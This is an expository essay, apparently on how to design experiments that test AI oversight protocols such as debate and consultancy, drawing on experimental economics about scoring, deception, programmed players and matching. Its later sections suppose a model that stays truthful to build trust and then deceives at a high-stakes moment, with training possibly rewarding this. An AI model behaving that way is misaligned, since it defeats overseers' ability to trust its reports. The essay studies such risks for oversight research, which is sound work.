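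Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what an expert earns by telling the truth with what the same expert earns by lying:

ASD = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂).

Here p₁ is the judge's probability for the true answer when the expert defends it, and p₂ is the judge's probability for the false answer when the expert defends it. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not sum to 1. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. A positive value means the expert does better by being honest. In a debate between equally skilled debaters who speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever side the expert takes, so p₂ is 1 − p₁.

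The figures below are invented to show how the two measures can disagree.

| Protocol | p₁ | p₂ | Judge's average probability for the correct answer, expert honest 50% of the time | Same, expert honest 90% of the time | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Consultancy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% | 0.29 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |

When the expert is mostly honest, the judge assigns the correct answer the lowest average probability under debate, but debate also gives the expert by far the strongest incentive to stay honest. The ASD doesn't depend on how honest the expert is, so an experimenter who uses it doesn't have to guess how often future experts will lie.

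The ASD can still mislead if used alone. A judge who distrusts everyone might believe a truthful consultant with 20% probability and a lying one with 5%. The ASD is then 1.39, higher than for the debate in the table, but the judge rejects most true answers. Experimenters should therefore also report p₁ and p₂. Assigned consultancy already provides both, because half the consultants defend true answers and half defend false ones.

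Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with a small AI model as judge. They used a squared-error version, with a maximum of 2, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Debate scored about 1.4, consultancy about 0.3, and an unaided judge 1.2. In consultancy, truthful experts therefore had less of an advantage over liars than if the judge had ignored both. These results apply to models with their own reasons for lying only if a model told to lie does it about as well. Human experts raise the same problem if they are reluctant to deceive.

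### Changing roles and changing protocols

Participants can keep one role throughout or rotate. Fixed roles give them more practice at a particular task, such as judging or defending false answers. Rotation gives them some understanding of the other roles. In pilot debates without judge participation, Michael and colleagues found that honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. A debater who has recently been a judge should be less likely to make this mistake. The 19 participants in their study served as both debaters and judges.

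Rotation has drawbacks too. Someone who has read a story can't judge a question about it, which complicates scheduling. A small group also develops its own customs. The judges in this study usually voted against anyone caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to, and debaters who also judged would have learned to expect this. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, who might have wanted the honest debaters to win. To test whether a protocol resists skilled liars, it is better to keep the same people in the dishonest role and pay them for getting better at it.

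Each judge can also see either one protocol (a between-subject design) or several (a within-subject design). A within-subject design compares the same judge across protocols, so differences in ability matter less, but experience carries over from one protocol to the next. A judge who has just watched a debater expose a lie may question the next consultant more sharply. The experimenter can balance this by having half the judges start with debate and half with consultancy.

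Michael and colleagues collected debates from February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. Debate's advantage remained statistically significant after they adjusted for who was judging, but only just (p = 0.0487). That adjustment can't remove the effect of introducing debate first. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced with debate but still learning consultancy, which may have favoured debate.

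*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a between-subject design, in which each person judged a single question, so that nothing could carry over from one debate to another. This design needs many more people. The study's 507 participants made 507 decisions, whereas 19 people made 413 in the earlier study. The 2026 study recovered some of the advantage of a within-subject design by asking judges for an answer both before and after the arguments. It also balanced each condition so that about half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. However, supervisors of AI systems will probably be practised judges, and hiring 500 people for long training is expensive. A within-subject design with a balanced order is more practical for studying practised judges.

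### Making the judge know less

The easiest way to create an expertise gap is to hide a text from the judge, as Michael and colleagues did. Their stories were fictional, so general knowledge was little help, and in 91% of debates judges started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. The experimenter can also show the text to other judges to measure how well a fully informed person would do. But Khan and colleagues point out that the judge needs some way to check quotations, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

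A judge who lacks a text may still reason as well as the experts. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence rather than better checking. A supervisor may struggle to follow a more capable AI system even when it shows all the evidence.

Experiments that use real expertise come closer to this problem. Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Lay participants judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. The experimenters had to measure and balance the judges' existing beliefs, and participants working from home could look things up. The exact size of the gap in knowledge between experts and judges is also unknown. Carro and colleagues compared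 their AI experts with AI judges using benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure.

Using a stronger model as the expert doesn't create a useful gap between expert and judge if the judge can answer the question alone. Khan and colleagues found no benefit when GPT-4 models debated general knowledge questions before the weaker Claude 2, although the same debate method worked when the questions were about stories hidden from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead gave some experts a calculator that the judge lacked. Such a tool changes what the expert can do, and the experimenter can remove it to see how much it mattered.

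Time limits are another way to adjust the gap between judges and experts. QuALITY, the reading test that supplied the hidden stories, gave some people 45 seconds with the text and others as long as they liked. Michael and colleagues used the results to select questions that most hurried readers missed and all unhurried readers got right. An experimenter could give judges the same 45-second limit, then relax it to five minutes or twenty and measure how much debate helps at each step. But a hurried judge lacks time rather than understanding, and may catch a bad argument that a less knowledgeable judge with more time would accept.

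### Dishonest experts, honest instructions

Experimental economists don't lie to participants. Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026) traces the rule to Smith, who thought lying to participants was immoral and feared it would make them stop believing the instructions, including the promise of payment. The journal *Experimental Economics* doesn't consider papers that involve deception.

Some evidence supports the practical concern that one researcher's deception can spoil another researcher's data. Gneezy describes an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, who deceived some participants, told them about it afterwards, and invited them back. Significantly fewer of the deceived people came back, and many of those who returned behaved differently in later games.

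Gneezy nevertheless argues for relaxing the rule online. People on recruitment websites also take part in psychology studies, where deception is common, and they may not know which kind of study they have joined. Economists may therefore gain little extra trust by never deceiving them. Gneezy would keep the strict rule in physical laboratories and allow some deception online, but no outright lies, when the benefits justify it. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, but a true statement can also deceive. For example, a man of 58 who says he is closer to 50 than to 40 hasn't lied, but the listener may think he is in his late forties.

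Deception harms oversight experiments more than most, because they measure whom the judge believes and why. A judge who suspects that the stated 50% is false may start from some other probability, and the experimenter won't know which. Gneezy also prefers the strict rule when an experiment needs careful control. Oversight experiments should follow it online as well.

Experimenters can still study dishonest experts. They can tell judges that a lottery picks the consultant's answer, that the answer is wrong half the time, and that the consultant earns more if the judge believes it, whether or not it is right. All of this is true, and any lies come from a participant whose incentives the judge knows. If experimenters also guarantee that marked quotations are genuine, that must be true too. To study a mostly honest adviser, they can have the lottery pick the correct answer 90% of the time and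 tell judges so, or use a model with a known record. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

Some designs need judges to face arguments that no participant made. Gneezy cites an experiment by Eckel and Wilson, who told people that they would play against both real and simulated opponents and would earn money only from the real ones. An oversight experimenter could likewise tell judges that they will see both prepared and live arguments and will earn money only from the live ones. It would be unacceptable to tell judges that a consultant is right about 90% of questions and then show them only the questions that the consultant got wrong. The statement would be true, but it would mislead judges about how much to trust the consultant in that session.

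## What is gained by replacing a participant with a computer?

When a human expert fails to convince the judge of a false answer, the protocol may have worked, or the expert may have been tired, unimaginative or sorry for the judge. Economists who face this kind of doubt often replace a participant with a program, called a computerized counterpart, whose behavior they know because they wrote it. People playing with it have little reason to be generous or spiteful, since a program can't benefit from money. If they still make choices that lose them money, they have probably misunderstood the game.

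### Kindness or confusion

In a public goods game, each player divides some tokens between a private account and a group account. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token a player kept paid that player 1 cent. Each token given to the group paid half a cent to each of the four members, so giving it created 2 cents in total but cost the giver half a cent. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing, but people in such games usually give a good deal at first and less later. They may give out of kindness or because they misunderstand the payoffs.

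To separate the two, Houser and Kurzban had 20 students play in groups of four people and another 32 play alone with three programs each, so that their gifts helped no one else. Before each round, the screen showed these 32 how much the programs would give and reminded them that their own choice could not change it. They still gave away 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the all-human groups. The ratio of these figures suggests that confusion accounts for about 54% of the giving among people. Gifts alongside the programs fell from 46% of tokens in the first round to 14% in the last, while gifts in the all-human groups fell only from 62% to 51%, so fading confusion could explain that whole decline.

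Some of the 32 may have given to save the experimenter money or to avoid looking greedy, which would make the estimate too high. But seeing the programs' gifts in advance made the game easier to understand, which would make the estimate too low. In a comment on the paper, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) kept people confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning in that state explained 41% of the change in gifts over time, which they treat as a lower bound. According to *Data from: Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), people playing with computers divide into the same types as people playing with each other, some matching what others give and some giving nothing. People who match a program's gifts can't be doing so out of fairness to a fellow player, so fairness may not explain the same behaviour among people.

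### Bargaining with a robot

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) used computer programs to study bargaining. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) describes the rules of this kind of game. Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that starts at $5.00 and shrinks to $2.50 after the first failure to agree and $1.25 after the second. The solution comes from reasoning backwards. In the third round, the first player can claim almost all of the $1.25, because the second player would get nothing by refusing. In the second round, the second player must therefore offer $1.25 and can keep $1.25. In the first round, the first player needs to offer only $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

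Participants offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to robots that they knew would play the solution, and $1.22 to such robots after being taught to reason backwards. Replacing the human opponent lowered offers by 27 cents, and instruction lowered them by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between $2.11 and $1.25 comes from limited calculation and some from fairness. The 27 cents may also include some caution, because a person might reject a low offer out of anger and a robot would not. Records of what participants looked at on the screen support the conclusion about limited calculation, since those without instruction did not study the later rounds in the order, or for the time, that backward reasoning requires.

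An oversight experiment could borrow this design to find out why judges believe false answers. One group of judges would read arguments from a live human expert. A second group would read the same text, knowing that a computer was replaying it, and a third would do the same after a lesson in checking quotations. Suppose the three groups accept the false answer 40%, 30% and 15% of the time. Ten percentage points of the error would then come from dealing with a live person, perhaps because judges dislike calling someone a liar, and another 15 would come from a lack of skill that training can fix.

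### Ninety experiments with programmed players

March's survey *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), later published in a journal as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021), reviewed 90 experiments of this kind. People generally act more selfishly and more rationally with programs than with other people. They often learn to exploit a program, even when it adapts to them and they know little about it beforehand. In one market experiment, though, people beat several standard learning algorithms but not a simple one that imitated successful behaviour.

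The effect of replacing a participant with a program depends on the game. In one experimental asset market, mispricing fell by half when a single person traded with programs and knew their strategy, which means much of the usual mispricing came from uncertainty about what other people would do. In auctions, the same substitution made little difference. An experimenter therefore needs to run the all-human version too, as 54 of the 90 studies did.

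Replacing a participant may also remove an important influence on the others. In markets where sellers post prices, economists often use programmed buyers that buy whenever the price is below their value. Human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would profit from paying it, and this restrains sellers. A programmed judge that only weighed evidence could remove a similar restraint from a debate, because it wouldn't punish obvious lies as the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues did. The safest participant to replace is the one whose behaviour the experiment isn't about, which in most oversight experiments is the expert.

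### A liar with a script

The simplest programmed expert follows a script, such as always quoting a true sentence out of context or always citing an authority that the judge can't check. Every judge faces the same attack at the same strength, whereas human experts may hold back because they are reluctant to lie. The experimenter can then change one thing at a time, for example by adding a live honest debater to test whether rebuttal defeats the trick. March calls this inducing a type, which means programming a player to behave in a way that a theory assumes but that real participants might not.

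A script tests only attacks that somebody has already thought of. People also learn to exploit fixed programs, so a judge who meets the same trick five times may learn to spot it without getting better at judging. Mixing several attacks with honest scripts makes each trick harder to learn to spot. A script also can't respond to a question its author did not foresee, so it is better suited to protocols in which the judge only reads.

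### An expert that plays perfectly

A more demanding opponent searches for whatever will work best against a given judge. In 2026, researchers built such opponents for a picture game, an improved version of a test from the original 2018 paper on debate. The judge, a small neural network, saw only four of each picture's 36 cells and had to assign the picture to one of ten classes, such as the ten digits. On handwritten digits, it was right 60.6% of the time when the four cells were random, compared with 99.2% for a similar network that saw the whole picture. An ideal helper who picked the four most useful cells could also bring the judge to 99.2%, so its accuracy depended heavily on which cells it saw.

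Consultancy here is the open kind. The expert, which sees the whole picture, names whichever class it can make most convincing and shows the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, the first expert names a class, and an opponent then chooses half of the cells to make that class look as unlikely as possible. In the two-turn version, where each side picks two cells, the value of naming class c is

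V(c) = max over a of [ min over b of p(c | a, b) ],

where a is the first expert's pair of cells, b is the opponent's pair, and p is the probability that the judge gives to c after seeing all four. This is called minimax play. The first expert chooses its pair expecting the most damaging reply, and names the class with the highest V.

An invented example shows how an opponent can change an expert's answer. Suppose the picture is a 1, but an unusual set of four cells makes the judge 97% sure that it is a 7, while the best set for 1 makes the judge only 95% sure. A consultant, who faces no opponent, will say 7. In debate, the opponent's best reply might cut the judge's confidence in 7 to 10% but its confidence in 1 only to 40%, so the first expert says 1.

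The researchers calculated perfect play for six sets of pictures. Three were ordinary collections of digits, clothing and photographs, and the other three were versions of these altered so that simple linear methods would do no better than chance. The figures show how often the first expert named the true class. In the column for random cells, the expert names the class that the judge finds most likely on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

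| Pictures | Random cells | Consultancy | Debate, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by as much as 23 percentage points. But it hardly beat random cells, and did worse than them on three sets. The researchers also varied the experts' strength by having them choose at random among their best few options, or their best few hundred. As the consultant grew stronger, it named the true class less often, while debate stayed roughly level. The opponent apparently helped mainly by stopping the first expert from using the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge.

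These results all came from a judge that had learned from random cells and did not account for someone now choosing them, much like the judge described earlier who keeps reporting 75% after dishonest consultants have improved. When the researchers trained each judge on the protocol it would face and let it see which class the expert had named, the advantage of debate disappeared. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4%, two-turn debate between 93% and 94%, and four-turn debate only 88% to 89%. On altered clothing, consultancy and two-turn debate both scored about 75% to 76%. The experts in these runs searched a sample of 1,296 possibilities instead of all of them, because the judge kept changing.

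Comparisons that use human judges are likely to make debate look better than it is if the judges don't understand how a consultant selects evidence. Experimenters should explain this selection to the judges and let them practise under each protocol before measuring anything.

One scoring rule in the same experiment failed because it often gave the experts no reason to reveal useful cells. The opponent named a class too, and each side was scored by the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two classes. Both experts often named the same class, which made the difference zero whatever they showed. Judges who couldn't see the named classes were right only about 58% of the time, although the first expert named the true class in 88% to 94% of cases. Letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible restored the incentive.

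Random evidence is more useful with pictures than with books, since four random cells usually give some information about a digit, while four random lines from a book rarely answer a question about its plot. The experts also exchanged no arguments in words, so the result is little evidence of whether reasoning can help a judge. Perfect play requires knowing how the judge would respond to every possible set of cells, and no human judge could provide that many responses. An experimenter could collect responses from many people and compute the best attack against their average, but any particular judge might resist it.

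### A language model told to win

A language model can answer questions and adapt its case without anyone having to calculate the judge's responses. But nobody wrote the model's strategy, so the experimenter loses the main advantage of a programmed player. It also isn't obvious what the model is trying to do. A student defending answer B can be paid $10 times the probability the judge assigns to B, but a model offered the same payment in its prompt will never receive the money.

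Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published studies that put language models through economic experiments. Four included hypothetical payments in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In the researchers' own tests of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, removing the payment did not substantially change how consistent the models' choices were, though raising the stakes made one of the smaller models less consistent. They still recommend stating the usual payment rule, so that the instructions match those given to people.

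These tests leave open whether a stated payoff can give a model a goal. They measured whether the model's choices were consistent with maximizing something, and a model can be perfectly consistent while maximizing something other than the stated payoff. Other parts of the prompt clearly affected choices. In games such as dividing money with a stranger, assigning the model an occupation changed its behaviour significantly in 48% of comparisons, and offering a list of options instead of asking for an open answer did so in 55%. If an experimenter tells a model that it is a trial lawyer and will earn $10 for winning, its behaviour may therefore reflect the occupation rather than the payoff.

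Doubling the payment is a reasonable way to check human experts' motivation, but for a model, reversing the payoff is more informative. The experimenter changes only the payoff stated in the prompt, which rewards the model either for the judge's belief in B or for the judge's accuracy. Suppose B is false. If judges end at 70% for B under both versions, the stated payoff had no effect, and the model was following the instruction to argue for B. If they end at 70% when the model is rewarded for belief and 30% when it is rewarded for accuracy, the model responded to the payoff, though it may still not have tried as hard as it could. Training a model by rewarding it for persuading judges changes the model itself, and a prompt may not reproduce the result.

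### What to tell the judge

A judge who knows that the expert is a machine may treat the same argument differently. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with 72 students in a guessing game known as the beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone reasons far enough, everyone chooses 0. Each student played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude.

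The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so everyone could share the prize. Both models had chosen 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. But a judge who overrates an expert's reasoning or goodwill could easily accept a false answer.

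The students always faced people first, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the game for longer. Without the one session that began with the three-player game, the difference in average choices shrinks to about four points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is then only marginally significant.

Other evidence suggests that people treat machines more harshly. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with games of trust and cooperation, which found that people were less inclined to cooperate with an AI agent than with a person. A judge might therefore respect a model's reasoning more than a person's and still feel freer to reject its answer. Merely suspecting that a machine is present can also affect how people act, but doesn't always. March describes an asset market in which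 price bubbles shrank when traders thought programs might be taking part. Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that people's uncertainty about whether one of the firms in a market used an algorithm had no significant effect on collusion.

The rule against deception means that judges must know when they may be dealing with a machine. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the argument, the experimenter can collect arguments from both people and models and draw one at random. One group of judges learns who wrote it. Another learns only that a person or a model was equally likely to have written it, which is also true. If the first group trusts the models' arguments more than the second group does, the label caused the difference.

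An experimenter can tell judges what the expert is rewarded for without showing them its full strategy. Most of the studies in March's survey explained the program's behaviour completely, which gives the experimenter the most control, but doing this with a scripted liar would reveal the answer. Houser and Kurzban's practice of announcing the programs' gifts each round has a related drawback. March points out that it turned a game of simultaneous choices into one where the student moved last, so the two versions differed in more than who was playing. Judges in an experiment should know about as much as a future supervisor, who will know that the expert is an AI system and roughly how its developer trained it, but not what it will argue next.

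The instructions should also state who receives the machine's winnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviews the instructions of more than 160 studies and finds that they differ drastically in how they handle the machine's payoffs and what they tell participants about them. In one public goods experiment in March's survey, contributions rose when a program's earnings went to another participant. When a language model plays the expert, the simplest rule is that nobody receives its winnings. But if a human debater in the same experiment loses money when the judge rejects an answer, the judge's sympathy for the human may explain part of any difference between the human and model results.

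### Models in the judge's chair

Language models could also replace the judge, at much lower cost than people, but a model can match people's average results while behaving quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for most of the colours, and the people were paid their gains in cash. In the version with three colours, they achieved 59% of the best possible total gain, and language models given the same chips and values achieved up to 62%. But the people proposed trades that looked fair and were often rejected, whereas GPT-4o made generous offers that the other copies usually accepted. Programmed players that calculated their best offers did better than either, achieving 74% to 80% across the versions of the game, by making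 greedy proposals even though many were refused.

Models also vary too little. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, the spread of choices, as a fraction of the possible range, was 0.23 for people, 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3. When dividing $100 with a stranger, GPT-4o offered $50 every time. It still passed a test of whether its choices could be told apart from human ones, because $50 is a common human choice and the test compared one choice at a time. Running one model a hundred times is therefore much more like asking one judge a hundred times than asking a hundred judges. If the model has an unusual weakness, every run will share it, and the narrow error bars will hide it.

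Rehearsing with model judges can still show an experimenter, before paying anyone, that an instruction is ambiguous, a question is too easy, or a scoring rule rewards both experts for saying nothing. It can't show which protocol works better for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct their beliefs but didn't help weaker AI models do so. An experimenter who tested only those models would have rejected a protocol that helped people.

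## Why play many rounds, and who should meet whom?

Playing many rounds lets participants learn the game, which experimenters usually want. If the same people keep meeting, it also lets them build reputations, which may or may not belong in the experiment. Someone judging a first debate is still getting used to the screen, the scoring rule and the ways experts mislead. After ten debates, the same person is a better stand-in for a practised supervisor. But a judge who has faced the same expert every time has also formed an opinion of that expert, who may have behaved well early on to be believed later.

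### Partners and strangers

Economists ran into this problem with public goods games, in which giving usually falls over the rounds. Players may be learning which choices earn the most, or they may give early on to encourage others and stop as the last round approaches. To separate these explanations, *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) compared "partners", who stayed in the same group of five for ten rounds, with "strangers", who changed groups after every round. Both could learn, but only partners could expect to gain much from a reputation.

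If reputation encouraged giving, partners should have given more, but Andreoni reported that strangers did. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, later collected 13 comparisons. Strangers gave more in four, partners gave more in five, and four showed no difference. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments*, disagree with some of the classifications, and they found no significant overall difference when they reanalysed Andreoni's data.

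Andreoni and Croson suggest that strangers may behave less predictably, in which case either group could come out ahead in a small experiment. They also note that people have to learn how to build a reputation, and a single ten-round game may be too short for that. Playing with the same people did have some effect. In separate experiments, Andreoni and Croson unexpectedly restarted the game after round ten, and giving rose more among partners than among strangers.

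### Ten judges and ten experts

"Strangers" can refer to several matching schemes. In random stranger matching, the experimenter draws new pairs each round, so two people may meet again by chance. Perfect stranger matching rules out a second meeting. Rotation matching also prevents a participant's choices from influencing, through other people, the partners they meet later.

Suppose ten judges and ten experts play ten rounds. With random matching, a judge has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the same expert in the next round, and meets only 6.5 different experts on average. The chance that a given judge meets all ten experts is about 1 in 2,756.

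Perfect stranger matching guarantees that each judge meets ten different experts, but a judge's decision can still affect what that judge faces in a later round. Suppose judge 1 meets expert A in round 1 and punishes a clumsy lie. Expert A may then tell the truth to judge 2 in round 2, making judge 2 more trusting. In round 3, expert B lies to judge 2, finds that it works, and tries it on judge 1 in round 4.

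In rotation matching, ten judges sit in one row and ten experts sit opposite. After each round, every expert moves one seat in the same direction, and the expert at the end goes back to the start. In round t, judge j meets expert j + t − 1, less 10 if the total exceeds 10. Judge 1 therefore meets experts 1, 2 and 3 in the first three rounds, while expert 1 meets judges 1, 10 and 9. Judge 1's first decision can influence judge 10 in round 2 and, through judge 10, expert 2 in round 3. But judge 1 met expert 2 in round 2 and won't meet that expert again until round 12. For the first ten rounds, a judge's decision can reach other experts through this chain only after the judge has already met them. In round 11, every judge meets their first expert again.

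*Rotations* (Kamecke, 1997) showed that a rational player will treat each round as a separate game only if the matching scheme has no "repercussion effects", and that rotating two equal groups achieves this efficiently.

Kamecke's result covers two-player games, so it applies to consultancy but not to debate, which has three players. For a debate experiment with eleven judges and two groups of eleven debaters, the experimenter can move one group by one seat each round and the other by two. Nobody then meets the same person twice in eleven rounds, but a player's influence can return to them through other players by round 7 at the latest.

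### Does the choice of strangers matter?

*Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas* (Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens, 2018) used the same ten-by-ten rotation for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated 18% of the time under rotation. With random matching, they cooperated 16% of the time in pools of six and 30% in pools of four, where the chance of meeting the same person in the next round was one in three. Cooperation in the pools of four was already about 20 percentage points higher in the first round, before anyone had seen how the others behaved, and the difference was gone by the last round, when no future rounds remained. This suggests that people were thinking about their reputations.

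A pool of six was enough to remove the effect in that experiment, but it may not be enough in general. Botelho and colleagues had students play a two-person public goods game and estimated that the students were 30 percentage points more likely to give nothing under perfect stranger matching than under random matching, though the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.055). Their results imply that a random pool would need about 17 people before players treated it like perfect stranger matching.

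For a consultancy experiment of up to ten rounds, rotation needs no more people than random matching, so there is little reason to accept the doubt that random matching leaves. In debate, perfect stranger matching also makes it harder for two debaters to reach the tacit agreement that logarithmic payment encourages.

### Repeated judgments are not independent

Rotation removes the reason to influence future partners, but people still learn from past ones. *Session-effects in the laboratory* (Fréchette, 2012) describes a game in which players choose numbers from 1 to 7 and their earnings depend on their own choice and the group's median. The first-round median differed between sessions, but in all 12 sessions it remained the median for all ten rounds, so chance differences at the start determined the outcome for everyone in the session.

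The same could happen in an oversight experiment. If an expert in one session invents a quotation and gets caught, the judge starts checking quotations, later experts find that inventing them no longer works, and the whole session becomes more honest. In another session, perhaps nobody invents one. Fréchette calls this a dynamic session effect. A static one, such as the influence of a particular experimenter, stays constant throughout the session. Rotation doesn't prevent either kind.

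Judgments by the same person are also related, because a careful judge is careful every time. Kim (2022), in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, shows the danger of treating related observations as independent, using ten invented observations, five from each of two treatments. The difference between the treatments is far from significant (p = 0.81). Copying each observation 50 times adds no information, but a test that treats the copies as independent gives p = 0.049.

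Real judgments are not exact copies, and the design effect measures how much information is lost. If each judge makes m judgments, and any two judgments by the same judge have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so a thousand judgments from 100 judges are equivalent to about 690 independent ones. Each extra round adds less information, and at this correlation 100 judges cannot provide more than the equivalent of 2,000 independent judgments, however many rounds they play.

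Correlation within sessions reduces the effective sample size more than the same correlation within judges, because a session contains more judgments. Ten judges who each make ten judgments produce 100 per session. If every pair of judgments in a session has a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and 1,000 judgments from ten sessions provide only as much information as about 168 independent ones.

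These figures apply to a between-subject design. In a within-subject design, the loss is usually smaller.

Economists disagree about which correlation to correct for. Fréchette considers it reasonable to group the data by session as a safeguard when the source of a session effect is unknown, though the reliability of this method with few sessions is uncertain. Kim prefers grouping by participant in most repeated experiments, and gives an invented four-session example in which grouping by session makes a nonexistent effect look highly significant. Oversight experiments should at least group by judge, which is enough only if judges in the same session don't affect one another. When judges and experts rotate, judges can affect one another through the experts they share.

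### One model, many users

Matching strangers suits experiments on how a protocol works in a single encounter. In deployment, however, copies of the same model meet every user. If the model tends to be accurate on small matters and deceptive on large ones, every copy has that tendency, even though the expert may seem new in each conversation. And if the developer trains the next version on users' ratings, one user's reactions affect the expert that everyone else meets, which is the kind of influence rotation is designed to prevent.

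Such an expert is better described as one long-lived player. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when it is in their interest to "cash in" on that reputation.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. A sender told a receiver about the state of the world, and the receiver learned after each round whether the message had been true. Benevolent senders always told the truth, while malevolent senders wanted to mislead. The fifth round mattered much more than the rest. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until that round and then lied, which earned more on average than the other strategies people used. Most receivers weren't cautious in the fifth round if they hadn't yet caught the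 sender in a lie.

A clean record is some evidence that a sender is benevolent. Suppose that out of 200 senders, 100 are benevolent, 25 are malevolent but wait for the key round to lie, and the other 75 malevolent senders have already lied. Then 125 senders have clean records, and 80% of them are benevolent. If every malevolent sender waited, all 200 would have clean records and only 50% would be benevolent, so the record would give no information. Training could push a model toward waiting if waiting is rewarded.

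To study this risk, an experimenter could keep some judges with the same expert, announce that one later round is worth ten times as much, and compare their accuracy in that round with that of judges who meet a new expert. To imitate copies of one model, ten human experts could agree on a strategy beforehand and share their winnings. Each judge would meet a different member of the team every round.

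### Advisers who are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). It agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants could not judge its quality by how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed.

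The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The third experiment also included a version in which the adviser stated an answer without discussion. The figures below show how often participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answer after each question? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
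|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI, answer only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: AI, answer only | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question on which the participant had little confidence. The adviser's record made a difference only when participants received feedback, and even then 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were.

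The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The results followed the same pattern. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.

In the fourth experiment, participants recruited online all received feedback and made a total of 263 final decisions. A good record helped the AI adviser but not the human one. Human advisers often didn't know the subject, and Jones and colleagues suggest that their poor explanations cancelled out the credit they earned for being right. Trust in the AI was high from the start. When it disagreed with participants on the first question, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Feedback therefore mattered mainly because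 it could lower people's initial trust.

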